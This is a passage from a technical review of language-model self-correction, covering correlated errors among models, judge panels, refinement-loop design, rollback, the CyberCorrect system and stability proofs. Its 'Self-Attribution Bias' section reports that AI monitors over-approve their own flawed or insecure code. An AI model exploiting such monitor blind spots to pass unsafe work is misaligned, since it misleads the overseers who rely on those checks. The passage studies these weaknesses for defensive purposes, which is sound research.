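The last two rows use measured correlations. The highest comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the website Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.822, 0.748 and 0.742, with a mean of 0.771. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The mean rose to 0.781.

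The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. By this definition, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because both forecasts would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events nobody could have foreseen.

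The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault, because all three models, which are now old, overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. Human forecasters on the site had about half the mean squared error of the best model, so at least some of what the models missed was predictable, although the humans could follow events as they unfolded.

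The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The mean correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and the first five supplied 90% of that. On two similar tasks, the nine were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges. Human annotators weren't fully independent either, but their corresponding figures were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8.

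All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These comparisons are slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody could have known in advance which judge would be best. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy and combining them with a standard statistical method. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters.

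The formula for m concerns averages, and a vote can behave quite differently. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions, and consider two ways in which their errors could fall:

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases each model is wrong on half of the four questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, so errors are uncorrelated between any two models. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in the first case and only one in the second. A perfect selector, which always picks a right answer if any model has given one, gets three right in the first case and all four in the second.

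Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a general proof that correlations between pairs of models can't determine β, the share of questions on which every model is wrong. This share matters because no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1 − β. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and errors in the answer key might account for some of the 17.

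All the models failed the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when a written answer was required. These shared failures largely disappeared when the same questions were multiple-choice, probably because at least one of 67 models will usually guess the right option. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a group of models look more diverse than it would be in ordinary use.

A revision loop can escape Chen's limit because it can produce an answer that no model gave at first. But a critic still has to recognise that the answer is right, which is often harder than producing it. On the Colombian legal questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

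### When a model judges its own work

In self-refinement, a model critiques its own output, so the critic is as similar to the generator as possible. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the disadvantage of this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had models solve problems from nine sets and judge whether solutions were correct. They then used the verdicts to calculate how much accuracy would rise if software kept requesting new solutions until the judge accepted one.

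Suppose a model solves 60 problems out of 100. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones accepts 54 right and 16 wrong, so 77% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers instead, the gain falls to about 3 points, even though it still accepts 90% of right answers.

The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger when they judged those of other models in the same family, and largest when they judged those of models from other families. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled those of the model they were judging.

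Shared mistakes are probably not the whole explanation. The Qwen3 models already checked their work while solving in 96% of their outputs, and the DeepSeek models did so in 73%, which left less for a second check to find. The cross-family averages also include many solvers weaker than the judge, and the weaker solvers' mistakes would be easier to spot.

A model may also fail to correct an error in its own reply that it can correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error, a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the blind spot as the proportional drop in accuracy from the first case to the second. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average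 was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

Showing a model its own draft as if someone else had written it may do little to help it catch the errors it really makes. The results above make this remedy look more effective, but many of the planted errors were ones that the models would seldom have made themselves. When Tsui used errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, presenting them as someone else's work led the models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8%. This result is more relevant to a correction loop, and it suggests that models would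 still miss roughly nine-tenths of such errors, either because they don't know better or because something else prevents them from noticing.

The same effect can weaken a monitor. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and the actions of software agents, and compared ratings of the same work in different parts of a conversation. When a monitor rated code in a new conversation, the probability that it rated a randomly chosen piece of code that passed its tests above one that failed was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model had written the code earlier in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply.

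The bias mainly raised the ratings of bad code. In one test, monitors were five times as likely to approve code containing a security flaw that the model had just introduced. Reasoning more before rating the code did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the cause seems to be the conversation itself rather than a belief about authorship.

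A developer could easily overlook this bias. In the coding test, when Khullar and colleagues placed another model's code in the conversation as if the monitor had written it, the score stayed at 0.99. A test on stored examples would have made the monitor look almost perfect. Moving the work into a new conversation avoids most of the bias and needs no second model, but it can't give the monitor knowledge it lacks.

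### Is it really self-preference?

When models choose between two answers, they often favour their own, and earlier sections described how a model's inflated view of its own translations grew over ten rounds. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of this bias has nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A question that is too hard for a model to answer may also be too hard for it to judge, so it sometimes picks its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is better.

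To separate the two explanations, they took cases where a judge compared its own inferior answer with a better one from another model. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a third model and asked again. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges voted for the replacement almost as often as for their own answers. Uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some real preference remained. For instance, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own inferior answers to general requests 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 points of that remained after correcting for uncertainty.

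*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that stronger models prefer their own answers more often, but largely because those answers are better. Judges harmfully prefer their own wrong answers mostly on questions where they perform badly. The paper also found that long reasoning before the verdict reduces this harm, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this in their controlled test.

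When a critic approves a wrong answer, the remedy depends on whether it favoured the generator or failed to recognise the mistake, though the effect on the person who receives the answer is the same. Switching to any other critic would remove the favouritism, but a different critic that finds the same questions hard would approve many of the same mistakes.

### Does a different critic help?

Choosing a critic from another developer reduces the correlation between its errors and the generator's, but often by too little to matter much. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that use each model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.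 With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

The formula for joint errors explains why. For a generator that is wrong 20% of the time, three possible critics compare as follows:

| Critic | Critic's error rate | Correlation with the generator | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
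| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Halving the critic's error rate helps more here than lowering the correlation by 0.10, so a developer who accepted a less accurate critic to lower the correlation could easily end up worse off.

Choosing models by their measured behaviour, not just by their maker, brings small but consistent gains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten benchmarks, with 0.2 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, 0.9 fewer on MMLU-Pro and 4.3 fewer on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 questions and left 5.5 more questions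 unanswered. Much of the benefit there came from disagreement that kept a wrong answer from winning the vote, which is useful if a person can then review the question.

Differences between models also matter in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike.

A single model can also check itself by solving the problem in two different representations. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to formal specifications, which are logical statements of what a program should do. A specification written by a model may not match what the user wanted.

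In one of their examples, the task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications from one model, 5 were correct and 8 made the same mistake of also allowing −1 when a valid position exists. A vote would have chosen the mistaken version, and a faulty program that returned −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 would then have passed the check, although the right answer is position 1 (counting from 0).

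Dai and colleagues cut the sampled specifications into fragments and used these to build two small formal languages. They chose the cuts so that each specification would be structured differently in each language. The model then wrote the specification from scratch in both, and the software accepted the result only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. Since the model couldn't reuse the structure of one version in the other, it was less likely to repeat the same mistake.

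This raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and 42.9% on a harder set, compared with the best of three simpler methods. On the harder set, the accepted specifications that allowed every intended output rejected 96.2% of faulty programs, up from 78.3%.

The method's success depended on how the two languages differed. Dai and colleagues also tried splitting the sampled specifications at random into two groups and building one language from each. In the example above, the same mistake then appeared in both languages, while the correct specification appeared in only one, so the software accepted the mistake. The full method also needs a solver that can prove two versions equivalent, which nobody has for essays or medical advice.

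The most dependable way to reduce the mistakes that the critic and generator share is to give the critic information the generator didn't have, such as a reference text, a search result or the output of a running program. This is how GPT-4 finally corrected the sentence about diabetic mice. A more capable critic can also help. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector specifically to find false claims that two models had both accepted. On familiar kinds of claims, it did worse than an ordinary but more accurate classifier of true and false statements. On new kinds of claims, the detector was only modestly better than chance.

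Suppose the developer in the opening example adds software tests that expose 6 of every 10 shared errors, and the generator can fix every error they expose. The limit on wrong answers falls from 10% to 4%. If the same model also writes the tests, the limit may fall by much less, because the model can misread the task in the same way when writing the tests and the program.

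## Which design choices keep a loop stable and accurate?

Better tests lower the share of wrong answers that a loop can end with, but the loop still has to settle on an answer. A developer can change the size of each correction, how late it arrives, what information the loop keeps from earlier rounds, and what standard the critic compares the draft with. The first three mainly affect whether the loop settles and how quickly. If the standard is wrong, only a better one can fix the problem.

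### How large should an edit be?

Theory favours small edits aimed at the reported fault, because changing parts of a draft that were already right moves it away from the target. Small corrections also protect against a noisy critic. Suppose each report of the error is off by a random amount with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. Each revision then adds k times that mistake to the draft, and after many rounds the variance v of the remaining error satisfies

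v = (1 − k)² v + k²σ², so v = kσ² / (2 − k)

For a critic whose word counts are typically off by 10:

| Correction strength k | Rounds to remove at least 90% of an error | Typical error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 words |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.8 words |
| 0.2 | 11 | 3.3 words |
| 0.1 | 22 | 2.3 words |

A small k in effect averages many reports, but it makes the loop slow. It also gives less protection against a steady push.

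Small edits worked better than full rewrites in one system for programming contests. *Solvita* (2026) describes how the system repaired failing programs either by patching a few lines or by rewriting the whole program, with at most eight rounds. With GPT-5.4, patching solved 136 of 165 problems and rewriting solved 125. On a harder set of 400, patching solved 197 and rewriting solved 165. Rewriting often broke something that the previous version had got right. When the whole approach was wrong, however, the model sometimes patched a deep flaw as if it were a local one and accumulated inconsistent edits.

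Models don't reliably make small edits unless asked. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 programs. About half of the programs needed only one token changed. In one case, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line bug by deleting 5 lines and adding 60. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average unnecessary change from about 20% of the program to 13%, and raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 2.3 percentage points.

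The benefit of local edits over full rewriting is less clear for prose. *MemMend* (2026) compared the two on answers to questions about stored memories. Local edits scored 0.8 points higher on word overlap with the reference answers but had no clear effect on judged quality.

A small edit must also be correct. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) compared ways of repairing files that configure cloud servers. A prompt that made the model list its specific changes produced the smallest patches, typically 7% to 9% of the lines, but scored only 32% to 42% for correctness. A loop that used a verification program scored 68% to 92%, with patches of about 11% to 15% of the lines.

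### Should the loop accept every change?

A gate is a check that must pass before the loop starts a revision or keeps one. A perfect gate would reduce the corruption rate w to zero, and the "verify-first" prompt reduced it to roughly zero for GPT-4o mini.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) trained gates to decide from a model's first answer whether to revise it. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task studied, which covered 29 open models. For Qwen2.5 7B on yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% with the gate. But for Qwen3-Coder 30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while accuracy with the gate stayed at 56.1%.

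Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that a gate was trained and tested on separate examples. A developer would need to compare a gate with both never revising and always revising, because a gate that improves on the original answers may still lose most of the benefit of revision.

A strict gate, which accepts only edits that improve the test result, can also lock in an early error. Suppose a program has two bugs and fails its only test until both are fixed. Each round has a 20% chance of fixing each remaining bug, independently, and never adds a new one. The strict gate discards any edit that fixes only one bug, so the loop needs a single edit that fixes both. The chance of that is 4% per round, or 28% over eight rounds. A gate that rejects only edits that worsen the result would keep the partial repairs and succeed within eight rounds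 69% of the time. In practice, it would also accept harmful edits that the test can't detect.

*Pioneer Agent* (2026) used a gate in a slower loop, which repeatedly retrains small models on examples of their failures. While training a spam filter, the system alternated between adding spam to the training data to catch more of it and adding ordinary messages to reduce false alarms. The gate caught the overcorrections. On a set of science questions, the system rejected every attempt from rounds 7 to 11 because none beat an earlier score of 72.6%. That score may have been close to the best possible, or the gate may have blocked changes that would have lowered the score at first but raised it later.

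### Checking while the model is still writing

Because a delay lowers the largest stable k, a developer whose critic is slow can make the generator wait, weaken the corrections or check sooner. *GLOVE* (2026), a system that corrects an agent's outdated memories, recovered slightly later from two changes in its environment when its checks were delayed. It recovered by episodes 26 and 45 when it could repeat an action to check a memory at once, and by episodes 32 and 54 when it had to check later.

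*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a way to check a mathematical solution while the model is still writing it. A program picks out each finished equation and compares its two sides numerically. If they differ, the program deletes whatever the model has written since that step and adds a note beginning with "Wait". The note usually gives the two unequal values, but not the right answer, and the model continues from there. The program interrupts at most three times per question.

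The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts per problem:

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

Answers grew only 6% to 7% longer. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with a detectable error and stayed about the same among the rest. For Qwen3 30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it had solved in one to three of four other attempts. The checks therefore seem to catch mistakes on problems the model can already solve.

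The baseline had no checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking early. The word "Wait" may also have helped, since adding it alone removed most of the blind spot in Tsui's experiments. The program checks each equation separately, so it can't detect a misread question followed by correct algebra.

How often to check depends on the cost. Suppose a check costs as much as writing C steps, each step has a small chance p of being wrong, and the loop checks every n steps. An error then wastes about n/2 further steps before the check finds it. The total cost per step is

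C/n + pn/2

which is smallest when n = √(2C/p). If one step in 50 is wrong and a check by another model costs as much as one step, the best interval is 10 steps. If a program can do the check for a hundredth of that cost, it should check every step. Elimelech and colleagues' checks took about 25 milliseconds each on an ordinary processor, so frequent checking made sense.

### Returning to an earlier draft

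Rollback restores an earlier draft when a revision makes the draft worse. If the software could measure the error exactly, rollback would prevent the stored energy V from rising. If the software relies on a critic's score instead, rollback only prevents the score from getting worse, and it may restore a draft that the critic overrates.

*PatchWrite* (2026) applies rollback to scientific manuscripts. The model makes a small edit, a program checks that the document still compiles and that its citations are valid, and the software restores the last good version if either check fails. This protects the document's structure well, but the checks don't test whether its sentences are true.

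Rollback should probably also remove the rejected draft from the conversation, because flawed drafts can mislead the model. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it kept refining its earlier attempts, while a majority vote among independent solutions became more accurate as the number of solutions grew. When Jiang and colleagues deleted earlier drafts, most runs still failed, so deletion isn't enough on its own. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that a model revising its own answers up to five times gained almost nothing after the first pass, and recommends using the computation for fresh samples or outside checks instead.

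### CyberCorrect

Wu and colleagues combined several of these remedies in CyberCorrect (May 2026), with GPT-4 as the generator. Its detector gives each draft a severity score

s = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × doubt + 0.25 × broken logic

Disagreement is the share of five sampled solutions whose answer differs from the most common one. Doubt is 1 minus the lowest confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the model states for any step. Broken logic is 1 if the model finds a step that doesn't follow from the one before, and 0 otherwise.

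In one example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the result, and the model adds the discounts to get 35%. Three of the five samples agree, the lowest confidence is 0.35 and the logic check fails, so s = 0.16 + 0.23 + 0.25 = 0.64. The controller prompts the model to multiply explicitly, and the model reaches the right answer, 32%.

The controller has separate instructions for arithmetic mistakes, missing steps and false premises. If the severity score, s, is above 0.7, the controller prompts the model to redo everything from the faulty step onward. Otherwise it prompts for a minimal edit. If s rises by more than 0.1, the controller goes back to the previous draft. If the answer changes and then changes back, the controller treats this as oscillation and returns the version with the lowest s. The loop ends when s levels off or after three rounds.

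The team tested CyberCorrect on 440 reasoning tasks. Overshoot here is the share of tasks in which s rose by more than 0.1 in at least one round, and oscillation is the share in which the answer changed and then changed back.

| Method | Accuracy | Overshoot | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | | |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification, the best baseline | 73.6% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
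| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| CyberCorrect without the convergence check | 76.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| CyberCorrect without rollback | 77.1% | 15.6% | 4.2% |
| CyberCorrect without the error detector | 72.4% | 19.3% | 12.1% |

The increase in overshoot without the convergence check is weaker evidence than it looks, because more runs continue to later rounds and s has more chances to rise. Overshoot also depends on CyberCorrect's own detector, so a rise in s doesn't prove that the answer got worse. Accuracy is better evidence, but the 3.1-point drop is only about 14 tasks and could be due to chance.

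Most of CyberCorrect's 6.2-point accuracy lead over Chain-of-Verification seems to come from correcting more wrong answers. It corrected 68.7% of the answers that started out wrong, compared with 58.3% for Chain-of-Verification. If both methods began with the same 58.4% accuracy, those corrections added 28.6 and 24.3 points, a difference that accounts for about 70% of the lead. To match the reported final accuracies, CyberCorrect must have lost 7.2 points by making right answers wrong, and Chain-of-Verification 9.1. CyberCorrect therefore made about one in eight right answers wrong, even with rollback.

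The published rules have some gaps. The disagreement score depends only on the five samples, so it is zero when they all agree with one another, even if they disagree with the draft. Rollback restores the earlier draft and the severity of its fault, but not the fault's type or location, so the next instruction may describe a fault in the discarded draft.

The benchmark also favours the method, because Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the tasks and planted the same three kinds of error that the controller has instructions for. Two people checked the tasks, but that doesn't remove the overlap. CyberCorrect beat Chain-of-Verification by 3.2 points on each of two public benchmarks, about half its lead on the team's own tasks. It also needs up to 20 extra solutions per question if the detector takes fresh samples for every draft.

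### A better standard of comparison

The remedies so far can't correct a fault that the critic never detects. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the quality of the feedback limits how well a refinement loop can work.

Solvita improves its feedback by creating its own tests. One agent writes tests and checks them against a reference solution, and another searches for inputs that break the program. With Claude Opus 4.6, the test writer alone caught 82.4% of wrong programs and passed 96.8% of correct ones. Together, the two agents caught 92.8% and passed 96.0%. If 20% of programs start out wrong and the tests stay the same, about 1.4% of all programs are wrong but pass, and more rounds won't fix them.

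Adding checks can also do harm. If a correct answer must pass ten independent checks, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, at least one will reject it 18% of the time. The loop then revises an answer that needed no change. *Sherlock* (2025) found that more expensive verification did not always improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, partly because redundant checks gave conflicting results.

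### Systems with a stability proof

*Stable Agentic Control* (2026) describes a system that defends company networks and has a proof of input-to-state stability. A language model chooses defensive settings from a finite list, using conventional programs to calculate the attacker's likely responses. The proof, verified with the proof checker Lean, uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that shrinks as the system settles, apart from the effect of disturbances. The result holds for any controller and any attacker that choose from their permitted lists, so the proof doesn't need a value for the language model's gain.

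Restricting the model to a list of allowed actions makes the guarantee independent of the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attacker's expected payoff by 59% compared with a simple fixed strategy, with identical results in 40 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also kept to the list but settled on worse defences. The system can't take useful actions that aren't on the list, and the proof doesn't cover attacker actions that the system's designers left out. Such a list is practical for network settings but not for essay editing, where nobody could list every useful edit.

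Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, studied agents that adjust a controller while it runs. Suppose the system's stored energy decays at rate γ when the agent changes nothing. Adaptation and delay slow this decay, and each switch between controllers can multiply the energy by up to ν. Averaged over time, the switches add ln ν divided by the time between them to the energy's growth rate. The system is stable if

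γ > L × adaptation rate + β × delay + (ln ν) / (average time between switches)

where L and β measure how sensitive the system is to adaptation and delay. An agent that also rearranges its workflow or changes its goals adds further terms on the right. An agent that adapts faster must therefore switch less often or respond sooner. In one simulation γ was 0.609, and adaptation, delay and switching used up 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, which left a margin of 0.217. With faster adaptation, longer delays and more frequent switching, the costs came to 5.27 and the system diverged.

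Switching between critics can make a loop unstable even when each critic works well alone. Suppose a loop uses one critic for accuracy and another for clarity. A round with the accuracy critic halves both errors but also adds the previous accuracy error to the clarity error, perhaps because the corrections are hard to read. A round with the clarity critic also halves both errors but adds the previous clarity error to the accuracy error. Used alone, either critic brings both errors toward zero over many rounds. If the critics alternate every round, the errors eventually grow by about 46% per cycle of two rounds. If each critic stays for three rounds at a time, the errors eventually shrink by about 41% per cycle of six rounds.

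As published, the general theorem has two requirements that conflict unless the controller's settings are all zero. The energy must be at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of everything in the system, including those settings, but it must also decay toward zero while the settings stay fixed. Measuring the size of only the physical system and the agent's memory removes the conflict, and the same argument then proves that these two settle. Eslami and Yu's simpler theorem, for adaptation and switching alone, doesn't have this problem.

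To use the result, an engineer has to know γ, L, β and ν, and each controller must already be stable on its own. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that these limits may be hard to verify for language models. Their simulations used small linear systems with no language model. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the small-gain theorem, but a proof checker can't establish that a particular model's gain is below a given limit.

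Other proofs cover individual actions instead of stability. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places a program between an agent and its tools, and proves that the program lets a call through, such as a refund, only if a formal policy allows it. When the program refuses a call, the agent can use the program's feedback to revise it. The guarantee would still hold if the agent kept proposing forbidden refunds and never finished its task.
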